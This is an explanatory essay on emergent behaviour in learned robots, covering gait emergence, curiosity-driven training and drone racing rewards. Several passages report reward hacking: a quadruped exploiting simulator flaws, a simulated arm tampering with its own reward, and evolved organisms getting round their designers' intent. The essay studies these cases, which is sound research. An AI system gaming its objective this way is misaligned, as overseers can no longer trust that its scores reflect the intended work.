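# Emergent behaviour in learned robot systems: design goal or side effect?

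## What counts as emergent behaviour in a robot that learns?

Emergent behaviour in robotics is behaviour that a robot or group of robots shows although nobody wrote it into the controller. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s used the term for the behaviour of small wheeled robots that ran a few hand-written rules. Engineers now use it mostly for robots whose controllers are trained. For example, a walking robot may settle on a gait that no one designed, or two robots may divide a job in a way that no one specified. Some designers set up training in the hope of getting such results. Others regard them as by-products of whatever quantity the training maximised, welcome if useful and otherwise faults to remove. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about what "emergent" means, and the meaning needs to be settled first.

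### How a robot learns

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) describe a thought experiment in which the staff of a research department leave paper and empty cans on the floor. The company president orders a robot that will roam the offices at night and clear up the litter.

A robot's policy is the function that turns what it senses into what its wheels and gripper do. A programmer could write the policy by hand, but in a robot that learns, it is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm sets those numbers to maximise a quantity called the objective.

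In reinforcement learning the algorithm works by trial and error. The robot acts, a program returns a numerical reward at each step, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. What it tries to maximise is the expected value of the return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this standard set-up for simulated agents on a grid, with a reward of −1 for every step and 50 for every target reached. Give the cleaning robot the same numbers and ignore the discount: a can reached in 12 steps is worth 38, and the same can reached in 20 steps is worth 30. Neither number mentions corridors, turning or which can to fetch first.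 The 50 is an outcome reward, a reward for a result that leaves the means open. A designer who wanted more say over the means could add a shaping reward, for instance a small bonus at every step for facing the nearest can.

Imitation learning uses examples instead of rewards. A person steers the robot through many rounds of cleaning, and training adjusts the policy to match the person's actions as closely as possible. The objective therefore measures how well the policy fits the data. Ronald and Sipper's own robot learned by a third method, an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of controllers, keeps the better ones and varies them. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, serves as the objective.

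Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so engineers often train a policy in a physics simulator and then run it on the physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. If several robots share a space, engineers can also use self-play, in which a policy trains with or against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or a rival that is training at the same time. Every improvement in one robot then changes the problem for the others, so the training conditions keep changing without anyone rewriting them.

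### A test built on surprise

According to Billing's 2010 review, *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, people in robotics call a behaviour emergent when the controller does not explicitly define it and it appears only in the interaction between the robot and its environment. Billing illustrates this with Herbert Simon's ant, a simple animal whose path across a beach is complex because the beach is complex. An observer who traces the path may wrongly infer that the ant is an elaborate navigator.

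This lets in nearly everything, since almost any movement of a robot depends on its surroundings. In the late 1990s three researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour by building it, thought that their colleagues were handing out the label far too freely. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions, in the spirit of Turing's test for intelligence:

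1. **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows that design describes the global behaviour of the running system, in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link from the interactions in L1 to the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

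Ronald and colleagues concede that people are easy to surprise, so they judge emergence by how long the surprise lasts once the observer has thought about it. Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white cells, passes this test. It turns one way on black and the other way on white, and flips the colour of each cell it lands on. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that runs on indefinitely in one direction, and this remains surprising even to an observer who knows the rules. They fail a wall-following robot by the roboticist Luc Steels, which had one behaviour for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles. Steels considered the wall-following emergent because nothing in the robot sensed or used its distance from the wall, but Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two behaviours can work out that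 the robot will follow walls. Simulated flocking is harder to classify. It clearly passed when it first appeared in 1987, but after years of use in computer graphics it perhaps no longer qualifies, although the birds' rules have not changed.

Two years later Ronald and Sipper applied the test to robots with evolved controllers. The design language describes sensor readings and motor actions, while the observation language describes behaviour such as wandering, wall-following and group foraging. An observer who knows every building block is still surprised by the result, so evolved robots pass. They add that designers usually write the fitness function in the observation language, which seems more important than the verdict. The designer of a simulated ant or flock writes local rules and watches what they add up to, whereas the designer of a learned robot starts with a description of the result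 and leaves an algorithm to find local rules that produce it. Anyone who rewarded the cleaning robot for picking up cans will expect it to pick them up, but will be surprised by how it does so and by the fact that a blind search found a way at all.

### The same circle, classified four ways

The flocking case suggests that emergence is partly a fact about the observer. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that it is entirely so. They imagine six agents spaced evenly round a circle, all travelling at the same speed, and an onlooker who can measure every position perfectly and knows nothing else. Several mechanisms fit the data:

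- The six are points on one rigid turning object, like ducks on a merry-go-round. Nothing has emerged.
- They are separate objects that an outside force carries round, with no interaction between them. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- They are vehicles with a one-bit sensor each. A vehicle turns at full rate one way when another is in view and at full rate the other way when none is. The circle comes out of these reactions, which makes it weak emergence.
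- Each runs a controller that an engineer designed specifically to form a circle round a target. This too is weak emergence, though Vega and Nowzari would not call the group a swarm, because the agents already have the circle as their aim.

The trajectories are identical in all four cases, so watching the robots cannot show which kind of emergence is present, or whether there is any. Two observers with different knowledge can disagree about the same behaviour and both be reasoning correctly.

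An obvious objection is that emergence then measures ignorance, and disappears as soon as somebody understands the machine. Vega and Nowzari quote the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson to this effect and largely accept it. They conclude that anyone who classifies behaviour as emergent has to state which body of knowledge the classification is relative to.

A natural way to decide whether a robot's behaviour is emergent is to check what its designers wrote. On this definition, a behaviour is emergent if it appears in none of their rules, demonstrations or reward terms, whether or not it surprises anyone. The simulated flocking birds of 1987, which part round an obstacle and rejoin, therefore still count as emergent in 2026, and so does Steels's wall-following. The definition admits many dull cases, and its boundaries are blurry. For example, a penalty on every step arguably covers "takes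 short routes" without mentioning routes. But two engineers with the same files should mostly agree on what counts, whereas they may not if they judge by their own surprise. Surprise is a separate, practical concern, because designers have probably not tested a behaviour that they neither wrote nor expected.

### Can anyone design for it?

If emergence required surprise, aiming at it would look incoherent. A designer seems to need to name a behaviour in order to aim at it, but would not then be surprised when it appeared. Vega and Nowzari describe predicting emergence as contradictory because the only way to know what will happen is to run the system.

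The usual reply is that designers choose the conditions and then select among the results. For the cleaning robot, they choose the sensors, the reward, the simulated offices and the length of training, but not the route. They run the process several times and keep the policy that cleans best. In Ronald and Sipper's story, the evolved robot disposes of 72% of the litter it finds, but the engineer cannot fully explain its strange trajectories in terms of sensors and motors. The engineer did expect something unforeseen, within bounds. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise birthday party.

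The reply is good, but it applies only to the conditions under which the system was selected. In a companion piece, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper describe an invented face-recognising scanner that identifies 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the entrance to city hall, where the lighting is different. The mechanism is familiar. The engineers selected a network that worked under one set of conditions, and nobody had tested it under any others. Ronald and Sipper remark that when surprise in engineering exceeds its expected bounds, it is almost always nasty.

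Roboticists were choosing conditions in this way well before learning became the normal method. Many of them started from Rodney Brooks's paper *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), which founded much of behaviour-based robotics, the practice of building a robot from simple, fast links between sensing and acting, with no central model of the world. Brooks ordered the robot's abilities into eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, then wandering without hitting anything, exploring, building a map, and so on up to reasoning about how objects behave. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running. The designer specifies each competence, and the robot's path through a cluttered laboratory results from how the layers respond to the obstacles there.

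Billing points out that engineers like modules because they can test each one before combining them, but emergent properties are by definition absent from individual modules. He also finds many robots of this school closer to "cute examples of clever design" than to solutions, since somebody had to handcraft every rule. Learning takes over the handcrafting, but testing modules separately still doesn't reveal the emergent properties.

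The ambition got a name around 1990, when Steels wrote of "emergent functionality" in *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*. He meant that the function a system needs arises as a side effect of its internal dynamics, or of its interaction with the environment, rather than from explicit design. His test case was a group of simulated robots that collect rock samples on a distant planet and bring them to a vehicle. Each robot moves in random directions, picks up a sample if it senses one, drops it at the vehicle, and turns at random when it meets an obstacle. Obstacle avoidance overrides random movement, as in Brooks's scheme. Steels also wanted the robots to form a path between the rocks and the vehicle, which would appear when there were rocks to carry, strengthen itself, and dissolve when the rocks had gone. *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence*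 (Steels, 1994) describes a still broader goal of building physical agents that can maximise their self-preservation in a changing environment.

In Steels's formulation, the function is both required and a side effect. The difference between a design goal and a side effect must therefore lie in what the designers do about the behaviour, rather than in how it came about.

### Means, group patterns and abilities

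People use the word "emergent" of at least three different things in learned robots, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

In the mildest kind of emergent behaviour, the designers specify the goal but not how to reach it, as with the cleaning robot's odd trajectories. They can check success directly by counting cans. Problems arise when a robot can raise the count without serving its purpose, for example by tipping out cans and collecting them again to earn more reward, which is a form of reward hacking.

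Group patterns are a different matter, because the thing that emerges belongs to no single robot. Altmann and colleagues give a formal version. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ be the policies of $N$ agents, let $\pi$ be the joint policy they make up, and let $F$ be a specification that a policy either meets or fails. A property is emergent when

$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N),$$

that is, when checking the agents one at a time gives a different answer from checking them together. In one of their grid worlds two agents start in separate rooms and each has to reach a target on the other's side through a single narrow gap. Each policy took shape without the other agent present and is fine alone. Run together, such agents lost performance noticeably, in ways that Altmann and colleagues consider potentially safety-critical. The same happened with agents that planned their routes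 and had learned nothing, which suggests that the fault lay in splitting a joint task into separate ones and not in learning as such.

In the remaining sense, emergent behaviour means abilities that appear with more data. Ronald and Sipper counted it as emergence when a neural network that classifies handwriting correctly classifies characters it was not trained on. The present-day counterpart is the robot foundation model, a large policy that engineers train on varied robot, image and language data and then use for many tasks. The designers may not know what the policy can do until somebody tries it, so they may not have specified an end against which to check the means.

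### Goal or by-product

Roboticists do not consistently treat emergent behaviour as either a design goal or a side effect. A Stanford University flyer (2020) for a workshop on emergent behaviours in human-robot systems describes some of them as undesirable side effects of misspecified objectives, and many others as significant contributions to performance that also influence other agents, including people. Over repeated interactions, people may adapt too, and conventions form between them and the robots. The organisers asked how to predict such behaviours, how to reduce their risks and increase their benefits, and which would be desirable in real applications. The last question makes sense only if emergent behaviour can be a design goal.

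One can tell whether a team is aiming for emergent behaviour from what it rewards, tests for, keeps and takes responsibility for. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to sweep litter into a corner before lifting it. The sweeping is a design goal, even though nobody thought of it beforehand, if the designers rewarded clean floors in order to leave room for such strategies, tested whether the sweeping still works in rooms with different furniture, chose this policy over others because of it, and take responsibility when the robot sweeps up an earring. If they noticed only that the score went up, the sweeping is incidental, though it can become a goal if somebody later notices it and starts testing for it. If the designers reward sweeping specifically, it is no longer emergent, because they have specified it. They can therefore aim only for a kind of emergent behaviour in advance, or choose a particular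 one after it appears.

Anyone who uses learning has arguably already accepted some unanticipated behaviour. Altmann and colleagues argue that if engineers can fully specify the behaviour they want from a software component, they can use the specification as the program, and there is nothing to learn. People who turn to learning therefore want solutions they did not entirely anticipate, but they also risk the system exploiting whatever their specification overlooks.

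The first step of the argument needs more support, because a full description of behaviour in the observer's language need not be a program in the designer's. An engineer may know the exact joint angles for every instant of a walking cycle and still need learning to find motor commands that produce those angles on gravel. This engineer uses learning but wants no novelty in the gait. The argument does establish that a designer who uses learning leaves something unspecified, if only the motor commands, but not that whatever learning supplies is worth having.

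The formula quoted above from Altmann and colleagues is neutral, since a team could meet a specification that its members fail individually. But when they trace the causes, they use "emergence" only for cases where the agents satisfy their local specifications and the whole system violates the one the designer intended. Emergence in that sense is a defect by definition, and the only sensible response is to reduce it. Ronald and Sipper see it as the unavoidable consequence of wanting machines to do things that people cannot specify and can only recognise on sight. A fair part of the disagreement over design goals depends on which of these definitions a writer starts with. If emergent behaviour is whatever the designers did not write, it may be good or bad, and one has to examine the result to find out.

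### Scale and control

The usual practical argument for leaving behaviour open is that it scales, but scaling has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is scalability in tasks, which means that a single method or policy can handle more jobs without being redesigned by hand for each one. Ronald and Sipper contrast the cleaning robot with a mail cart that follows painted lines. The cart does exactly what the engineer planned, but a new building needs a new track layout. The cleaning robot needs no new layout, but it does need retraining on site, and the designer understands the new policy no better than the old one.

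A group of robots is scalable if it keeps working, or works better, as it grows. Steels measured this with his rock collectors, repeatedly doubling the group from 8 robots to 256, with 100 samples to fetch, and averaging over 50 runs. Adding robots reduced the time to find the samples but not the time to carry one back, because each loaded robot still had to find the vehicle by chance on its own. Steels concluded that adding robots was not enough and gave them a signal to steer by, which weakens with distance from its source. A policy may well keep working as the group grows without working better.

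Human control likewise covers several powers, which can come apart:

- **Specifying**: laying down, before or during training, what the robot is to do or must not do.
- **Adjusting**: changing its behaviour afterwards, for instance towards slower and more careful cleaning, without starting over.
- **Intervening**: stopping or overriding it while it runs. Vega and Nowzari take the sheepdog as their model here, a single guide that moves a whole herd without directing each animal.
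- **Answering for results**: being the person or company that has to justify the robot's conduct and bear the cost when it goes wrong.

Radio delay would prevent people on Earth from steering anything on Steels's planet, so they would have to exercise nearly all their control before launch, and would still be answerable for the outcome. The cleaning robot's owners can switch it off at any time but cannot predict which way it will turn next. Ronald and Sipper thought that this answerability should determine how strictly such methods are checked. In their view, a classically engineered product needs only modest checks, because well-understood theory shows where it can be trusted, but if a design uses any emergent technique, its testing should be stringently reviewed before anyone approves it. They recognised that engineers must then work out how to test a machine for behaviour that nobody has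 thought of.

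## How does an objective produce behaviour nobody specified?

An objective ranks a robot's behaviours but doesn't generate them. The robot's body, the physics and the surroundings determine which movements are possible and how much effort each one takes. The training algorithm has to come across a good movement before that movement's rank can affect what the robot learns.

### Walking or trotting

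Suppose that a four-legged robot has two ways of moving. At a speed of $v$ metres per second they use this much power, in watts:

$$P_{\text{walk}}(v) = 20 + 60v^2, \qquad P_{\text{trot}}(v) = 50 + 20v^2.$$

Both formulas describe the body and the ground. The designer writes only a target speed $v^*$ and a charge for energy:

$$\text{score} = -w\,|v - v^*| - P(v).$$

The weight $w$ states how many watts a speed error of 1 m/s is worth. No gait appears in the score.

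With a large weight, say $w = 200$, the best policy holds the target speed, so the choice of gait depends only on the power term. The two gaits use the same power where $20 + 60v^2 = 50 + 20v^2$, which gives $v^2 = 0.75$, or about 0.87 m/s. At 0.5 m/s walking needs 35 W and trotting 55 W, while at 1.2 m/s walking needs 106 W and trotting 79 W. So if training finds the best policy, the robot walks below 0.87 m/s and trots above it. It changes gait much as a horse does, although nobody wrote a rule for this.

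Changing the legs, the terrain or the reward weight can change this result. Springier legs that cut the fixed power needed for trotting from 50 W to 30 W lower the changeover speed to 0.5 m/s. A ditch that only a trotting robot can clear rules out walking at every speed. The weight matters most. With $w = 40$ and a target of 1.5 m/s, trotting at the target scores −95, but walking at a third of a metre per second scores about −73, the best possible score, so the robot learns to walk far below the target speed. Real rewards have the same weakness. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that policies that learn gait, balance, speed and economy all at once are sensitive to how the designers weight the terms.

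The example leaves out how the algorithm searches for a gait. It has no list of gaits to choose from, so a real policy starts with random twitching and improves by small changes. Once a robot has learned a slow, wasteful trot, every small change towards walking may make it stumble, so it keeps trotting. Engineers call this a local optimum.

### Gaits without a gait term

In 2017 engineers commonly tuned rewards by hand to get a particular way of moving. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, kept the rewards simple and varied the ground instead. They trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a quadruped and a humanoid) on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and low platforms, and generated a new course for every attempt. The quadruped's reward at each step was

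$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2,$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ stands for the motor torques. The quadruped learned to jump gaps, climb some obstacles and walk round others.

The planar walker is a clearer example. Its reward penalised any torso height other than 1.2 above the feet, yet it learned to crouch under platforms. Lowering the torso by 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.5 per step, while each unit of forward speed adds 10. Crouching therefore increased the total reward when it let the walker keep moving forward under a platform.

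Heess and colleagues also found that the walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller, because it has to clear a hurdle by chance before the reward can reinforce clearing it. All of this was in simulation.

Four years later, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) applied the energy argument to a physical robot in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They rewarded the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped, for moving straight at a set speed without falling, and penalised it for using mechanical power. They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. A walk emerged at 0.375 m/s, a trot at 0.9 m/s and a bounce at 1.5 m/s, and the physical robot used the same footfall sequences as the simulated one. In simulation, the three gaits used 30.7, 41.2 and 90.7 units of energy per metre. A conventional controller with hand-coded footfalls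 used 87.0, 77.2 and 93.9, but it was not designed to save energy, so the difference is weak evidence against hand-coding.

In the paper's experiments, the familiar gaits emerged only when training included both a penalty for energy use and slightly bumpy terrain, though the title mentions only energy. Without the penalty, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, in a way that could burn out real motors. With the penalty but on perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits.

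Fu and colleagues then tried to train one policy for all speeds. When they trained it on randomly mixed speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. It learned all three gaits when they first used the separate policies as teachers and then withdrew them. The energy penalty was the same in both cases, so the training method determined whether bouncing appeared.

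This bears on an apparent conflict with newer work. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a later Unitree quadruped, the Go2, on rough ground. They rewarded it for following speed commands and set soft limits on torque, joint speed and posture. The further a movement exceeded a limit, the less the rewards for that step and later ones counted. The robot bounded when trained without a penalty for energy use. Adding the penalty made it trot and cut its cost of transport (energy divided by weight times distance) by 76%, from 1.18 to 0.28. But it trotted at every speed instead of walking at low ones.

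Kordos and colleagues suggest that they may have got no walk because their penalty applies to power and not to energy per metre. The toy numbers show how that could happen. Choosing the wrong gait wastes 26 W at 0.3 m/s and 60 W at 1.5 m/s, so a penalty on power does little to correct the gait at low speed. Per metre, the waste is 88 J at the slow speed and 40 J at the fast one, so a penalty on energy per metre would have more effect at low speed. However, Fu and colleagues also penalised power and did get a walk. They trained one policy per speed, whereas Kordos and colleagues trained a single policy across the whole range. Fu and colleagues lost their third gait when they did the same. That difference in training seems at least as good an explanation, though nobody has run the comparison on one robot.

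Learned controllers settle on one gait often enough that *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents its method as a remedy. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) measured what a robot loses by using only one gait. They trained a simulated quadruped to use each of eleven imposed gaits on seven kinds of terrain and compared the results. Every gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and performance measure. The trot, which usually emerges when designers leave the gait open, used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations.

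Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy that could coordinate its legs freely, and in most cases it was not the best. They take this as a sign that free learning can get stuck in local optima. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because all these policies were rewarded for tracking speed, with some general smoothing terms, and the free policy had the lowest joint acceleration in most conditions. It may have done well on its actual objective and poorly on measures outside its reward. Either way, a gait that emerges from training is not necessarily the most economical one.

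### When two behaviours score the same

At 0.87 m/s, walking and trotting score equally under the hypothetical robot's objective. Exact ties between gaits are rare, but a trot that begins on the left front foot ties with its mirror image at every speed. When the objective doesn't distinguish between two behaviours, details that the designers probably considered routine determine which one the robot uses.

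One such detail is the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the chance events of training. In the experiments of Heess and colleagues, the planar walker learned the same skills whatever the seed. The humanoid, which has 21 actuated dimensions compared with the walker's 6 joints, moved in markedly different ways when only the seed changed. Some of the odd gaits were also slower to learn or performed worse in the end, which suggests local optima, while others were different solutions that performed just as well.

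Policies that score similarly in simulation can perform very differently on a physical robot. The bounding and trotting policies of Kordos and colleagues scored similarly on the speed reward, with average errors of 0.17 and 0.19 m/s. Adding a 20-millisecond control delay to the simulation raised the errors to 0.47 m/s for the bounding robot, which spent about a quarter of its time in the air, and 0.26 m/s for the trotting one. On a physical course with 10 and 20 cm steps and a ramp, the bounding policy failed all five attempts and the trotting policy succeeded in four.

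The random seed used in training can also affect how a policy performs on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) describes a physical humanoid walking on soft ground with extra weight. Policies from one training method performed inconsistently across seeds, while a method that disturbs the joint torques during training produced steady walking with all three seeds tested.

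Designers also influence the outcome by choosing where each practice attempt begins. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started a simulated arm reaching for an object, touching it, holding it in the air, or with the object nearly in place. They used the same reward for every task, mostly for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal. The arm learned to press a table leg against the table to improve its grip before screwing it in. It put a drawer into a cabinet without a stable grasp, by flipping it repeatedly and then pushing it. The starting positions included sampled grasps, which made gripping easy to discover, but training produced a different method for the drawer.

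### Curiosity and its opposite

All these rewards name a task, if only moving forward. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, removed the task altogether. They trained a second network, $f$, to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and action $a$, and rewarded the robot for the prediction error:

$$r = \tanh\!\left(\eta\,\lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2\right).$$

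The constant $\eta$ scales the error, and the tanh keeps the reward below 1. Since $f$ learns from the robot's own experience, its errors shrink wherever the robot has spent time. The reward for any one behaviour therefore falls as the robot repeats it, and the policy shifts to other behaviours.

A simulated arm first pushed two cubes around a bin and up its slanted walls. After about 25,000 episodes, it could reliably lift a cube without using the walls. At around 70,000, it was balancing cubes on their edges, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once. A simulated humanoid learned to balance, then to swing its arms for longer steps, to stand on one foot and to sit down. The simulation ended an episode if the torso tipped too far, but sitting down safely did not trigger this.

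Most of these behaviours vanished as training went on. Researchers usually treat curiosity as a way to explore, and keep only the policy for the final task. Groth and colleagues propose keeping the intermediate behaviours too. They saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and made five randomly chosen copies available to a new policy learning to lift the red cube. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 sped up learning about as much as hand-designed auxiliary rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

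This is probably the clearest case of designers setting out to collect behaviour they had not specified. Its weak point is selecting the useful behaviour. Groth and colleagues knew they wanted lifting and could measure it, but nobody had a reward function that could detect most of what the robots did. They say that telling useful skills from useless ones remains an open question.

Rewarding an agent for familiar states can produce elaborate behaviour, just as rewarding it for novelty can. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, describes agents that receive more reward when their current state is more probable under a running model of the states they have already seen. In the video game Tetris, falling blocks keep disturbing the board, and clearing rows keeps it looking familiar. The agent learned to play almost perfectly, matching an agent rewarded for the game itself.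 An agent on a simulated treadmill jumped forward to stay on, and one at the edge of a cliff braced itself against the ground.

Berseth ran curiosity-driven agents in the same settings. In Tetris they built ever more varied patterns of blocks and their scores fell, and the simulated body jumped off the cliff. So neither reward produces useful behaviour by itself. The surprise-minimising agent needs an environment that keeps disrupting its situation, because in a still, empty room it could presumably do nothing and score well. The curious agent needs things worth discovering and some protection from dangerous new experiences, such as falling. Much of the complexity in both cases comes from the environment, as it did for the jumping quadruped.

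### Reward hacking

The robot that ambles when its designer wanted a run is a small example of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises: a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. Write $\tilde J$ for the expected score under the reward as written and $J$ for the score under what the designer wants. Hacking is possible when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

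$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

With $w = 40$, the slow walk is $\pi'$ and the full-speed trot is $\pi$. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree under this definition.

Kordos and colleagues removed the limits on torque, joint speed and posture from their quadruped's training. The policy still appeared to cross fairly difficult terrain, but it did so by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, moving in ways a physical Go2 could not. It exceeded the limit it broke most often in 53% of control steps, compared with 0.5% with the limits in place.

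*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a method for preventing reward hacking, partly on a simulated arm that has to reach targets. The researchers deliberately added a small region where the arm could tamper with its own reward. Random movement was very unlikely to uncover this loophole. But when a legitimate target happened to lie inside the region, a standard learning algorithm consistently found the loophole, because practising the intended task led the arm there.

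Evolutionary algorithms have a longer record of producing behaviour nobody specified. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which simulated organisms got around what their researchers intended or exposed unnoticed bugs in the code. Its successor, *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and attributes both celebrated discoveries and exploits to the same optimisation process. Researchers record such stories because they are surprising, so the collections show how varied exploits are but not how often they occur.

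The claim about a common process holds for the examples here, which involve the same kind of trade. The planar walker incurred a small posture penalty to gain a larger speed reward, and the ambling robot incurs a speed penalty to avoid a larger power penalty. People call the first behaviour a skill and the second a hack because they wanted the walker to get past the platform and did not want the other robot to move slowly, but neither preference is part of the reward calculation.

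### Incidental to what?

Designers who call a behaviour "incidental" may mean that they did not intend it, or that nothing in the training favoured it. Only the first is true of the Go2's trot. The reward has no term for trotting, but the trot disappears when the energy penalty is removed. A designer who knew how much power each gait uses could have predicted the trot.

The two meanings require different tests. To find out whether training favours a behaviour, engineers can repeat the training with many seeds, then remove one reward term or terrain feature at a time. If the behaviour appears across seeds but disappears when a particular reward term is removed, that term was rewarding it. If it appears with only some seeds while the score stays level, as with some of the humanoid's gaits, it is incidental in the stronger sense. An engineer who wants to keep such a gait has to save that particular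 network, as Groth and colleagues do with their snapshots, or write a reward term for it, because retraining may well produce a different gait.

Exploits can result from the objective itself, even though they often look like accidents. The reaching arm found its loophole reliably once a target lay there, and training with a new seed would probably not have prevented it. The designers did not intend the behaviour, but their reward favoured it, so it is likely to return until they change the reward or the environment.

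## Does rewarding the result work better than prescribing the behaviour?

A designer who wants a drone to win races can reward it for winning, or reward it at every moment for flying as a fast drone ought to fly. Most teams that have trained racing drones chose the second approach, and some of their drones have rivalled champion human pilots. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared the two approaches in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* and concluded that rewarding the win works better, provided the drone trains against a rival.

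### Four ways to train a racing drone

The usual shaping reward in drone racing pays for progress towards the next gate:

$$r_t^{\text{prog}} = d_{t-1} - d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the drone to the centre of that gate at step $t$. A drone that gets 10 cm closer in one step earns 0.1, and a drone that drifts 10 cm away loses 0.1.

Pasumarti and colleagues rewarded events instead. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its opponent, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. They subtracted penalties for crashes and for fast turning commands, and they describe the turning penalty as a way to save energy. The reward had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking.

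They tried both kinds of reward with one drone and with two:

- **Dense, alone.** One drone trains on the progress reward, as in most earlier work.
- **Sparse, alone.** One drone trains on the gate and lap rewards, with nobody to race.
- **Dense, with a rival.** Two drones train together on the progress reward, plus a reward for every metre gained on the other.
- **Sparse, with a rival.** Two drones train together on the gate and lap rewards. This is the method that Pasumarti and colleagues propose.

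In the two-drone setup, each drone had its own network, and the researchers kept whichever policy got the higher reward in training. They did all the training in simulation, for a 32-gram quadrotor whose maximum thrust is just over three times its weight.

The lemniscate track had five gates in a space 5 m square, and the drone passed one of them twice per lap. The complex track was 8 m by 7 m, with six gates, and included a manoeuvre called a split-S. Both tracks also had a version with obstacles, placed so that the drone had to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The policies received no obstacle positions, so they had to learn from experience which parts of the room to avoid.

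### Alone on the track

The researchers first flew the two policies that had trained alone, giving each 50 simulated runs of three laps on every course.

| Course | Reward | Average lap (s) | Average speed (m/s) | Collisions | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate | Dense | 4.76 | 4.07 | 0 | 100% |
| Lemniscate | Sparse | 5.29 | 3.57 | 0 | 100% |
| Complex | Dense | 5.68 | 5.01 | 1 | 98% |
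| Complex | Sparse | 6.42 | 4.30 | 16 | 94% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | Dense | none | none | 175 | 0% |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | Sparse | 5.72 | 3.95 | 12 | 98% |
| Complex with obstacles | Dense | none | none | 0 | 0% |
| Complex with obstacles | Sparse | 10.08 | 4.58 | 69 | 0% |

On clear tracks, the progress reward worked better. With the sparse reward, laps took 11% longer on the lemniscate and 13% longer on the complex track. This is unsurprising, because a drone with no opponent presumably always counts as leading and so earns the same 10 points for a gate whether it arrives early or late. Only discounting and the time limit on each attempt give it a reason to hurry.

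With obstacles, the drone trained on progress never completed a lap on either track, while the drone trained on gate and lap rewards completed 49 of its 50 runs on the lemniscate. Neither drone had trained with a rival, so the difference must come from the reward or from luck in training. This is the study's best evidence for rewarding the result instead of prescribing the behaviour. Luck is hard to exclude, though, because all 50 runs used the same trained drone from different starting positions. On the complex track with obstacles, the drone trained on gate and lap rewards completed a few single laps but no full run.

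### Head to head

In simulation, the policy trained on sparse rewards with a rival raced each of the other three policies 50 times on every course and won 91.17% of its races on average. Against the policy trained alone on a progress reward, it won all 50 races on the clear lemniscate and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track, where the progress reward worked best.

The average slightly overstates how well the winning policy races. In three of the twelve pairings, the opponent had not completed a run of that course when it flew alone. In two more, the opponent was the dense policy trained with a rival, which also failed in its races on the courses with obstacles. The winning policy did worse on the lemniscate against the drone trained alone on sparse rewards (62%) and the one trained with a rival on dense rewards (66%). Pasumarti and colleagues say the opponent often flew into it or behaved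 erratically.

Drones trained alone had also never encountered another drone, so their losses may have had little to do with the reward. The dense set-up with a rival should control for this, but it did no better and often lost more races than the drone trained alone on progress. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that two dense terms are hard to balance. The overtaking term also rewards every metre of lead, even though a drone can win by any margin.

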